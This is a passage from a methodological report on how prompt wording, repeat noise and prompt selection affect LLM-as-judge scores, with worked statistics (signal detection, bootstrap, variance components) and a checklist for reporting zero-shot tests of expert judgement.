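Subtracting the judge's own noise prevents a tester from blaming the wording for it, but the subtraction has a strange side effect. Suppose a judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under wording A and $q_k$ under wording B. Two verdicts under different wordings agree with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. Two verdicts under the same wording agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$ for A and $\sum q_k^2$ for B. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

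$$\Delta\text{JSS} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

averaged over items. Squaring makes small differences in probability almost disappear, and a noisy judge tends to have many small differences where a consistent judge has a few large ones.

Suppose two hypothetical judges rate summaries either 3 or 4. The first always repeats its ratings under the same wording. It gives every summary a 4 under wording A but lowers one in five to a 3 under wording B, so its $\Delta\text{JSS}$ is −0.20. The second rates at random, giving each summary a 4 with probability 60% under wording A and 40% under wording B. Its repeated ratings match 52% of the time under the same wording and 48% of the time across wordings, so its $\Delta\text{JSS}$ is −0.04. Wording B lowers the share of 4s by 20 percentage points for both judges, but $\Delta\text{JSS}$ makes the noisy judge appear five times as stable.

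Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always repeated its coherence rating when the wording stayed the same, but it did so for only 66.8% of summaries when the wording changed. Its loss of 0.332 was the largest of any judge. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its rating only 63.0% of the time when the wording stayed the same and for 62.8% of summaries when it changed, a loss of 0.002. DeepSeek was therefore slightly more likely than Llama to change its rating of a summary when the wording changed, even though its smaller loss makes it look more stable.

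The same thing can happen to a single model. The researchers also tested Haiku through an agent harness, software that lets a model work on longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of 50, and the researchers could not set the temperature. Haiku's repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though Haiku had become less consistent on both measures.

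Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore did not interpret any result with a repeat agreement below 0.90, which excluded 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. The rule makes the coherence effect look larger, since the average loss is 0.158 without it, but coherence and factual accuracy rank above the other two tasks with or without the rule. A simpler precaution for readers is to look at both agreement rates, not just the difference between them.

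Prompts for expert judgement tasks often ask the model to reason before it answers, as the plain LMCA prompt does, and this may make its verdicts less repeatable. In Yorke's experiment, repeating the default setup, which included reasoning, changed 21.2% of outcomes. When she asked for the verdict alone and dropped some related instructions, a repeat changed only 5.6%. If the written reasoning added the noise, a test like JudgeSense, where the judges mostly gave short answers at temperature zero, will be harder to run well on judges that reason at length.

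### Do the two wordings ask the same thing?

The biggest weakness of JudgeSense is that no independent person or model confirmed that the paired wordings were equivalent. A program checked that both wordings asked for the same set of answers, named the same quality and did not reverse the meaning of "yes", but it could not check whether both would lead a careful reader to apply the same standard. For example, one wording asks the judge to "fact-check" a statement, and another asks whether the statement is accurate. The first might reasonably call for more suspicion, and if it does, a judge that becomes stricter is following its instructions.

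A badly matched pair of wordings can easily make verdicts appear to change when they haven't. In the withdrawn version of the benchmark, one wording asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other wordings, and a judge that answered every question correctly would have seemed to contradict itself.

This problem seems unlikely to explain the large effect on coherence ratings. All five wordings for that task name coherence and define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent. They differ in phrases such as "rate the coherence of this text" and "score this text's coherence". These seem to mean the same thing, yet verdicts changed most on this task. The problem is more serious for factual accuracy, where the average effect was less than a third as large and a slight difference in strictness might explain it.

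In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) used five wordings for each judging task and had three annotators rate how far each pair of wordings required the same evaluation. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which suggests that the annotators found the wordings similar but not equivalent. For example, one original prompt uses the criterion "understandable", which its paraphrase replaces with "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal clause could be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

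The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.89 when models repeated the same prompt. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their main table, although they report 0.24 elsewhere. Some of that drop probably comes from real differences between the wordings. But people given the same varied instructions had a kappa of 0.80, so the differences affected their verdicts much less.

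The human figures may be less impressive than they look. The paper describes them as normalised to a scale from 0 to 1, while kappa normally runs from −1 to 1. If the researchers rescaled kappa this way, the human figure of 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, which would still be above the models' average but much closer to it.

Neither study establishes how large the effect is for expert judgement. JudgeSense included no OpenAI models, few of the largest models from other companies and only English prompts. None of its four tasks involved judging an argument or a research proposal. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges, having them compare pairs of answers many times. Switching between equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, but the whole study covered only 29 tasks.

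### Moral judgements under five wordings

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on judgements closer to the ones in this report. The researchers needed to know how models judged a person's behaviour when someone else asked. They used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 posts that express unpopular opinions. For each post, they gave the model five wordings, such as "please comment on" or "what do you think about" the narrator's actions. Another model then classified each free-text answer.

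For each post, the researchers measured the share of the five wordings that produced the most common verdict. Across six models, this share averaged 0.88 to 0.97 on the moral judgements and 0.82 to 0.92 on the opinions. At least four of the five wordings therefore typically produced the same verdict, and the researchers called the verdicts relatively stable.

When four out of five wordings give the same verdict, two wordings chosen at random agree only 60% of the time, because the fifth disagrees with the others in four of the ten possible pairs. GPT-4o's average share of 0.926 on the moral judgements means that two random wordings agreed on about 85% to 89% of posts. Its share of 0.837 on the opinions means that they agreed on only about 67% to 78%.

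The first of these ranges is similar to the agreement across wordings that many judges showed on factual accuracy in JudgeSense. However, Li and colleagues did not subtract the variation that occurs when the same wording is repeated, and the model that classified the answers may have added errors. Their figures therefore measure how often the recorded verdict changed, but not how much of that change the wording caused.

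The moral verdicts had two possible labels, and the opinion verdicts had four: agree, disagree, partly agree or take no position. All six models were less stable on the opinion verdicts. The posts also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of labels, but the result fits the pattern in the coherence ratings.

### Why ratings move more than choices

Rewording an instruction can change more verdicts on a rating scale than on a good-or-bad judgement, because a scale has more boundaries between verdicts. Suppose a model gives each summary a score between 1 and 5, then rounds it to the nearest whole number. If a new wording raises every score by 0.2, a summary at 3.4 moves to 3.6 and its rating changes from 3 to 4. If the scores are evenly spread, 20% of the ratings change, because there are four boundaries and 5% of the summaries are within 0.2 below each one. A good-or-bad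 judgement has only one boundary, so the same shift would change 5% of the verdicts.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this explanation by combining ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low". The average loss on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so the width of the scale accounts for about three fifths of the effect. Coherence still had the largest loss of the four tasks, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factual accuracy. Splitting the ratings at a different point would have given a somewhat different result.

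Most of the changes on the original scale were also small, typically one point. A change from 3 to 4 has little effect on mean absolute error or a correlation, but it reverses the decision for an editor who publishes everything rated 4 or above.

Asking a judge to choose between two texts may also reduce the effect of rewording. A wording that makes the judge more lenient will probably make it rate both texts higher, leaving the better one ahead. This advantage depends on the texts being clearly different. In the relevance task, one passage was fully relevant and a human assessor had rejected the other. The preference task included only pairs where most human voters favoured the same response. These choices were fairly easy, and harder ones would probably be less stable. When Yorke repeated her default setup, the outcome changed on 43% of the prompts where the judge had shown no overall preference,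 but on only about 5% of those where its preference was strong.

A yes-or-no judge may change fewer verdicts simply because it has fewer answers to choose from, so fewer changes don't make it more reliable. Two judges who answer at random will agree half the time on a yes-or-no question and a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts matched more often across wordings on yes-or-no tasks than on rating tasks (0.32 against 0.14). After correction for chance, the order reversed, with a kappa of 0.21 on the yes-or-no tasks and 0.28 on the rating tasks. A yes-or-no answer can also hide a change in the judge's confidence. If its confidence in "yes" falls from 95% to 55%, it will usually still answer "yes".

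### Why stable verdicts can still be wrong

All of these measures compare a judge's scores with its own scores under other wordings. A model that scored the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise at 0.9 under every wording would be perfectly stable on that item, even though the experts scored it near zero.

A model can rate coherence consistently under different wordings and still often disagree with experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the 25 judges on this task, but its rating matched the experts' rounded average for only 45% of the summaries. It gave 83% of the summaries the same rating under both wordings, so on at least 37% it must have disagreed with the experts both times while giving the same rating. Testing more wordings would not have revealed this disagreement, though many of those ratings may have been only one point off.

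A judge can also be consistent because it follows an irrelevant rule. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The two judges with the strongest position bias, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, also had a repeat reliability of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict on every repeat, however its instruction was reworded.

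Individual verdicts can change while the overall score stays almost the same. In Yorke's first two default runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. Subasic and colleagues similarly found that the best of their five wordings improved the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.02 over the original. A published correlation may therefore describe a judge fairly even when its verdict on any one submission depends on the phrasing. An author whose paper the judge rejected would care more about the individual verdict.

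The changes in verdicts don't always cancel out, so rewording the instruction can also change how models rank. When Subasic and colleagues used the judges to compare four models' answers to factual questions, the models' rank positions changed in 43% of the comparisons between wordings. On one set of conversations, the rank positions never changed.

Making judges more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model clarify, not just paraphrase, the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha. Their agreement with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), so the study found no sign that the clearer rubric had brought the judges closer to the experts.

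## How can the effect of the prompt be separated from the skill of the model?

Rewording an instruction can change a model's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Testers also revise prompts to improve the score. If the score rises, the new prompt may have explained the task properly for the first time, or it may have revealed the answers. We would expect good judgement on new items only in the first case.

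### What a prompt change can do

A prompt can clarify the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that underspecified prompts cause a significant part of prompt sensitivity, and that fuller instructions gave higher and steadier scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives an extreme example from a multiple-choice test. One of five wordings didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses to it hit the length limit. When Messing counted those responses as wrong, differences between prompts made up 70% of the uncertainty in the average score, compared with 2.7% when that wording was left out.

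If a model scores higher with a clarified prompt, that is good evidence of skill, since the model could evidently do the task once the task was clear. To check whether the original prompt was ambiguous, a tester can give both versions to people and see whether they also do better with the clarified one. The tester should take the clarification from the raters' own rubric and write it before looking at the model's mistakes.

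A prompt can also get the model to reason more. A higher score is then evidence of what the model can do with that much reasoning, so the tester should report how much it used. The best way to check the effect of reasoning is to keep the wording fixed and change only the reasoning effort, as in the test where Claude Fable 5's score on AI safety proposals rose from 48% to 60%. A change in verdicts isn't enough to show that reasoning helped. When Yorke asked a judge for the verdict alone, without reasoning, the share of outcomes that changed was 28 percentage points higher than when the test was repeated unchanged. There was no answer key, so the result doesn't show which verdicts were better.

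Some prompts only move the model's threshold, the point at which it switches from "no" to "yes". Signal detection theory separates this from skill. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where $H$ is the share of true cases that the judge accepts, $FA$ is the share of false cases that it accepts, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(FA)\right)$$

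Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the judge tells the two groups apart, and a judge that guesses has a $d'$ of 0. The criterion, $c$, measures how strict the judge is. If a new prompt changes $c$ but not $d'$, the judge has become stricter or more lenient but no better at telling good from bad. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias models towards one answer mostly moved the criterion. They also changed $d'$ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so a change that small is weak evidence that a prompt has affected skill. With ratings on a scale, a tester can compare how well the judge ranks the items with how large its errors are, as in the earlier example of models A and B.

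Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used a simple control for threshold shifts. Their models' tasks included deciding whether online comments were toxic. The researchers wrote eleven one-line edits of the starting prompt, which changed only how strict the model should be when unsure. If a carefully tuned prompt gains no more than the best of these edits, a shifted threshold is enough to explain the gain. On Amharic, one tuned prompt raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments) by 6.1 points, more than any of the edits did.

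A prompt can hint at the expected answer, for instance by stating how many of the critiques in a test are bad. *Represented but misread* works out how far such information should move an ideal judge. Changing the stated share of "yes" cases from 20% to 80% multiplies the judge's odds of "yes" by 16 for every text. A gain from such a hint is not evidence of skill. The tester can reverse the hint and see whether the gain becomes a loss.

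Hints can also be less obvious. Suppose someone sees Claude Opus 4 fail on the Aunt Dahlia critique and adds a line to the prompt telling the model to check whether a critic has confused mentioning an "ought" with asserting one. The model may well then get that item right. To find out whether it can apply this distinction or just rejects this type of criticism, the tester needs new items, including some where the critic is right that a premise asserts an "ought".

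Solved examples can show a model the answer format, how strict the experts are and roughly how common each answer is. A gain from examples shows what the model can do after adaptation, so it can't count towards a zero-shot score. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity* found that examples removed most of the sensitivity due to underspecified prompts, so part of the gain may be clarification that a fuller instruction could also have provided. One way to test this is to shuffle the examples' labels. If the score doesn't fall, the model wasn't learning the experts' standard from them.

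### From 0.54 to 0.76 with the same model

A 2025 contest entry shows several of these effects in one model. The CheckThat! contest asked systems to label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse et al., 2025) tried different prompts with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On English sentences, a basic prompt reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.54, and a longer prompt based on the human annotators' guidelines reached 0.66. Adding six randomly chosen examples raised the score to 0.76, and twelve examples gave no further improvement.

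In the table, precision is the share of the sentences the model labelled subjective that were in fact subjective, and recall is the share of subjective sentences that the model labelled correctly. The published figures fit a set of 484 sentences, 122 of them subjective. The last three columns are calculated from those counts.

| Prompt | Macro F1 | Precision | Recall | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
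|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 48% | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Guidelines | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 22% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Guidelines and six examples | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 9% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Yes-or-no question | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 22% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Neutral category names | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 7% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

With the basic prompt, the model called nearly half of the objective sentences subjective. The guidelines made it stricter, so it raised fewer false alarms but also missed more subjective sentences. A stricter threshold alone would have left $d'$ at 0.5, but $d'$ rose. With a $d'$ of 0.5, even the best possible threshold would have given a macro F1 of only about 0.58 on these sentences. The rise in macro F1 from 0.54 to 0.66 therefore reflects both a shift in threshold and a real improvement in telling the sentences apart.

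The six examples improved $d'$ more. Making the guidelines prompt as strict as the few-shot prompt would have left its score at about 0.66, so the change in threshold explains almost none of the rise to 0.76. Each $d'$ has a standard error of roughly 0.14, and the calculation assumes that the evidence for both groups follows normal curves of equal width, but these differences are too large for either to matter much.

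The two prompts at the bottom of the table have almost the same macro F1 (0.71 and 0.72), but they would suit different users. The model found 70% of the subjective sentences when asked the yes-or-no question. It found only 47% when the categories had neutral names, such as "Category 1", but it also made far fewer false alarms. Comparing only the macro F1 scores would miss this effect of the wording.

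Whether GPT-4o-mini beat RoBERTa also depended on the prompt. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.70. GPT-4o-mini scored lower with either of the first two prompts and higher with six examples. The score with the guidelines is the fairest zero-shot score here, because the human annotators had the guidelines too.

### Picking the best of ten prompts

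Elbouanani and colleagues compared their prompts on development data, and the contest then scored their final system on separate sentences. A tester who compares prompts on the test items and reports the best one will get an inflated score, even if the prompts are equally good.

Suppose that ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and that a tester tries each on the same 200 items. The standard error of each score is

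$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. Some prompts will score above 50% by luck and others below. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt should therefore score about $50 + 1.54 \times 3.5$, or 55.4%, though it is no better than the rest. With 100 prompts, the expected best score is nearly 59%. With ten prompts and only 92 items, the size of the benchmark of AI safety proposals, it is about 58%.

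In practice, the errors are correlated, because every prompt is tested on the same easy and hard items. If the correlation between any two prompts' errors is $r$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of the ten prompts would score about 52.7%. If all the prompts led to identical verdicts, there would be no inflation.

A tester can estimate the inflation from the actual verdicts without knowing this correlation. Marchenko and Somov used the following procedure, known as a bootstrap:

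1. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original items, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on the new set.
3. Subtract the gain that the prompt had on the original items, so that any real advantage disappears and only noise remains.
4. Record the largest of the remaining gains.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and average the results.

All the prompts share the same resampled items, which preserves the correlation between their errors. On one set of English comments, the best of 36 prompts improved accuracy for the worst-served identity group by 1.9 points. Chance alone would have produced an average gain of 2.7 points, which is enough to account for the improvement. On another task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt's gain exceeded what chance would produce. Chance has more influence when prompts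 are compared on their worst group, because the lowest of several scores is itself noisy.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and score it on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is necessary even though the model's weights never change and it can't memorise the items, because the tester's choice of prompt still depends on them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) checked the theory by choosing among rewritten prompts on small sets and scoring the winners on separate items. The winners' advantage was smaller on the separate items, by about as much as the theory predicted from the noise.

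Choosing a prompt on one set of items and scoring it on another keeps the score unbiased, but doesn't guarantee a good choice. With 200 items, a tester might use 100 to choose and 100 to score, and the score on either half would have a standard error of 5 points. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that choosing prompts from a handful of labelled examples brought little average improvement over a random prompt, and had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13%. The report should also note when someone chose the prompt using expert labels, because the prompt has then benefited from solved examples even if it contains none.

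A tuned prompt may suit only the model it was tuned on. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly helped Google's Gemma 3 12B on the group that had originally done worst, then tried them on two other models. None of the gains carried over, and some became significant losses. Comparing several models with a prompt tuned on one of them therefore gives that one an unfair advantage.

Published scores may contain some of this inflation. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, and found that most reported scores were above the median for plausible prompts. This can happen if a developer publishes the result from the prompt that worked best during development, even with no intent to cheat.

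### How often the choice changes a conclusion

Researchers often use a model's labels to answer a further question, and a poor choice of prompt or model can then lead to a false conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science, with at least five prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing statements on the economy than Labour manifestos. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels and the human labels gave different results on whether there was a significant difference, or on its direction.

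The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. These error rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. When the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Random labels gave an overall error rate of 53%, mostly because they hide real differences.

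For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, so someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it. This is about what we would expect from repeated testing. With 18 models and five prompts, there are 90 tests, each with a 5% chance of a significant result by luck alone. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant 99% of the time. The 31% figure is more worrying, because it applies to researchers who pick one reasonable setup and have no wish to cheat.

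Some of those errors are less serious than others. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are practically identical. Errors were most common near the threshold but also occurred well away from it. However, the study excluded texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Such texts are very common in expert judgement tasks, so error rates there could easily be higher.

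Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering accounted for less than 1% of the variation their analysis could explain. Wording may still matter, because the analysis recorded only whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief, so it couldn't detect the effect of a particular phrase. It also adjusted for label accuracy, which hides any benefit a good prompt has by making the labels more accurate.

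### Testing over many prompts

Testers can make a result less dependent on one wording by trying many prompts and reporting the distribution of scores. The average is the expected score for a prompt picked at random. The worst score matters to an editor whose staff all write their own instructions. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, prefer quantiles. The median is typical performance. They interpret the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve.

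Running 100 prompts on every item would cost 100 times as much as a normal test. Their method, PromptEval, runs only a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest. It borrows a model from school testing, where a pupil's chance of answering a question depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. In PromptEval, the prompt takes the pupil's place:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

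Here $\theta_i$ measures how well prompt $i$ works and $\beta_j$ measures how hard item $j$ is. On an item with a $\beta$ of 1, a prompt with a $\theta$ of 1 has a 50% chance of producing a correct answer, and a prompt with a $\theta$ of 2 has a 73% chance. The method spreads its runs evenly over prompts and items, estimates the $\theta$ and $\beta$ values from the answers, and predicts the results for the pairs it didn't run. Each prompt's score combines its real and predicted results. More complex versions also use features of the wording, so that results from one prompt can help estimate how well similar prompts work.

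On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, PromptEval estimated the quantiles of scores across 100 prompts with about as many runs as it takes to test two prompts in full. The median was easy to estimate, but the extremes needed more runs. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini compared answers from four similar models under 100 versions of the judging prompt. Only 2% of the possible runs were needed to estimate the distribution of scores well. The models' ranking changed under 36% of the prompts.

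The names of the quantiles can mislead, because a 95% quantile over 100 machine-made paraphrases shows how a lucky paraphrase performs, and an expert who understands the task may write a quite different prompt. The highest and lowest scores also contain noise from the choice of items, so treating the whole spread as an effect of wording would repeat the mistake of reporting the best of ten prompts.

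### Splitting the uncertainty

To find out how much of the spread is due to wording, a tester can split the variance into parts. Suppose that a judge rates $N$ items under $V$ wordings, with $R$ runs of each combination. The variance of its average score is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}$$

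The first part comes from differences in difficulty between items, and the second from wordings that are better or worse overall. The third comes from wordings that help on some items and hurt on others, and the last from random variation between identical runs. This is a simpler version of Messing's formula.

In an invented example, a judge gets 59% of items right, and the variances are 0.14 for items, 0.0016 for prompts, 0.04 for the interaction and 0.06 for repeats. The prompt variance means that scores from equivalent wordings typically differ from their average by 4 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of the judge's score under four designs.

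| Items | Prompts | Runs of each | Model calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 3.0 |

With one prompt and 200 items, the usual formula would give a standard error of 3.5 points, but this leaves out the error from the choice of wording, which can shift all the scores together. Running everything ten times hardly reduces the error. Using ten times as many items can't bring it below 4 points, since every item still uses the same wording. Using ten prompts on the original 200 items reduces the error most and requires no new expert ratings.

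In this example, the prompt accounts for less than 1% of the variance of a single answer but 57% of the variance of the average over 200 items, because averaging mostly cancels out the other sources of variance but not the prompt's. The prompt's share can therefore be small in one analysis and large in another, even for the same judge.

To estimate the four variances, the tester needs a pilot that runs several wordings on the same items more than once, such as five wordings on 30 items with two runs of each. Half the average squared difference between two identical runs gives the repeat variance, and standard software can estimate the rest. One wording is not enough. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that verdicts from one judge under one wording contain no variance that belongs to the judge alone, so no statistic can recover the judge's reliability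 from them.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings of written requests to illustrate how agreement between repeated runs can overstate reliability. Identical runs had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as sources of error. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method, not the behaviour of real models.

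In real data, the choice of judge often matters more than the wording. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between judge models made up 44% of the variance of the average score, and the overall effect of wording less than 0.5%. He also found that, with 2,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Averaging over several judges fixes this if the aim is a good verdict. Someone measuring the skill of one particular model has to keep that model as the judge, and can vary only the wordings, items and runs.

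### What can a tester learn with few or no expert labels?

Expert ratings are expensive, so it would help to know in advance whether a model is likely to judge well. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) looked for signs, measurable without labels, that a model would do badly. They gave four models rows from 31 data tables and asked for the probability of some fact about each row, such as whether a patient would return to hospital. They used 316 tasks, including extra ones built from the same tables. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

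The spread of a model's probabilities was the most useful sign of how well it did. A model that gave nearly everyone the same probability usually did badly. GPT-4o-mini's AUC averaged 0.72 overall, but 0.84 on tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. Across the 31 main tasks, this spread explained about 60% of the variation in success for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B.

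Asking the model how well it expected to do was less informative, and almost useless with the smaller models. Good results on one question about a table were also a poor guide to results on other questions about the same table. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between tables, and the rest was between questions on the same table. A model that judges the clarity of funding proposals well may therefore not judge their feasibility well.

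These tasks had recorded outcomes, so the finding may not carry over to expert judgement. The narrow range of Gemma's scores for grant applications would at least have been a warning, visible even without reviewers' scores. But a wide range is weak evidence of accuracy, because the model may be confidently wrong, as Claude Opus 4 was about Aunt Dahlia. If the tester tells a model to use the whole scale, its scores may also spread out without becoming more accurate, and the tester would lose the warning.

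A prompt can also improve a model's reported confidence without improving its judgement. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models whether a source text supported various claims and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Adding a warning to the prompt that the model had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" reduced the average calibration error by 4.5 percentage points in models that predate the later 2025 releases and by 3.6 points in newer ones. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.7 points in the older group and didn't change in the newer one.

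Hsiao's full prompt also asked the model to argue for both answers before choosing. It lowered accuracy by 1.8 points in the older models and raised it by 0.7 points in the newer ones. Prompting advice can therefore go out of date, and a tester who reuses an old prompt may underestimate a new model.

The confidence scores sometimes contained information that the verdicts didn't use. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to two claims, with 95% confidence in one and 55% in the other, and its "yes" answers at 55% confidence are usually wrong. A stricter cut-off would then make it more accurate. Hsiao measured the gap between a judge's own verdicts and the verdicts it would give with the best cut-off, and found that the gap was close to zero in newer models. This check needs labels, and Hsiao chose the best cut-off on the same items used for scoring. The measured gap is therefore somewhat too large,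 for the same reason that the best of ten prompts looks too good.

Choosing a prompt without labels has worked poorly so far. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) tried to predict which of several prompts would be most accurate, and its choices were on average only 15.6% as effective as the best prompt. Even a small set of expert ratings can therefore be worth the money. A hundred rated items are too few to separate two good prompts but enough to reveal a judge that is close to guessing. Baumann and colleagues found that analysing 100 human labels alone kept false discoveries to about 10%, while adding uncorrected model labels raised the rate to 30–40%, although the small human sample missed more real differences.

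### What a report should state

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers fix their models and prompts in advance and publish the results of every combination they tried. Kishore adds a checklist for studies that use model ratings. Applied to a zero-shot test of expert judgement, their advice and the problems above suggest that a report should include:

- the complete prompt, with any rubric, and whether the human raters worked from the same rules
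- the exact model version, the date, the reasoning effort and the sampling settings
- every prompt the tester tried, how they chose the final one, and whether they used expert ratings of the test items to do so
- the median and range over several equivalent wordings, and who checked that they were equivalent
- how often the model repeats its verdict when nothing changes
- the share of answers that the program couldn't read, and how the tester counted them
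- one measure of ranking and one of scale or threshold, since a prompt can improve either without the other
- the result of guessing, the agreement between experts and the estimated ceiling
- an interval for the score, with a note on whether it allows for new items, new wordings or only new runs

Messing notes that the published intervals for several well-known benchmarks are based only on repeated runs, and advises readers to treat them as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

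In the CheckThat! example, GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot entry would be a macro F1 of 0.66 with the annotators' guidelines, next to 0.54 with the basic prompt. It would also include a note that the researchers had compared several other prompts on the same sentences. The few-shot score of 0.76 would go in a separate row.

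## What does a poor score say about what the model could do?

GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 on the CheckThat! sentences rose from 0.54 to 0.76 without any change to its weights, so the basic prompt had understated what the model could do. Any score from a plain prompt may do the same. It is a lower bound on the model's ability, because the best result over all possible ways of asking can't be worse than the result from one of them:

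$$\max_{p} S_p \geq S_{\text{plain}}$$

Here $S_p$ is the model's true score with prompt $p$. The inequality is trivial, but it means that one prompt that works is enough to show that a model can do a task as tested, whereas showing that it can't would require ruling out every other prompt, and nobody can try them all. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have often got models to show abilities that earlier tests had missed, sometimes long after release.

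### Performance and competence

Psychologists have the same problem with babies and animals, and they address it by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. For example, an English speaker who says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", but one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

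Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tested them without asking them to hold anything. They showed babies an object that rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the babies stared longer at the floating one. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases, but never learned the grammar.

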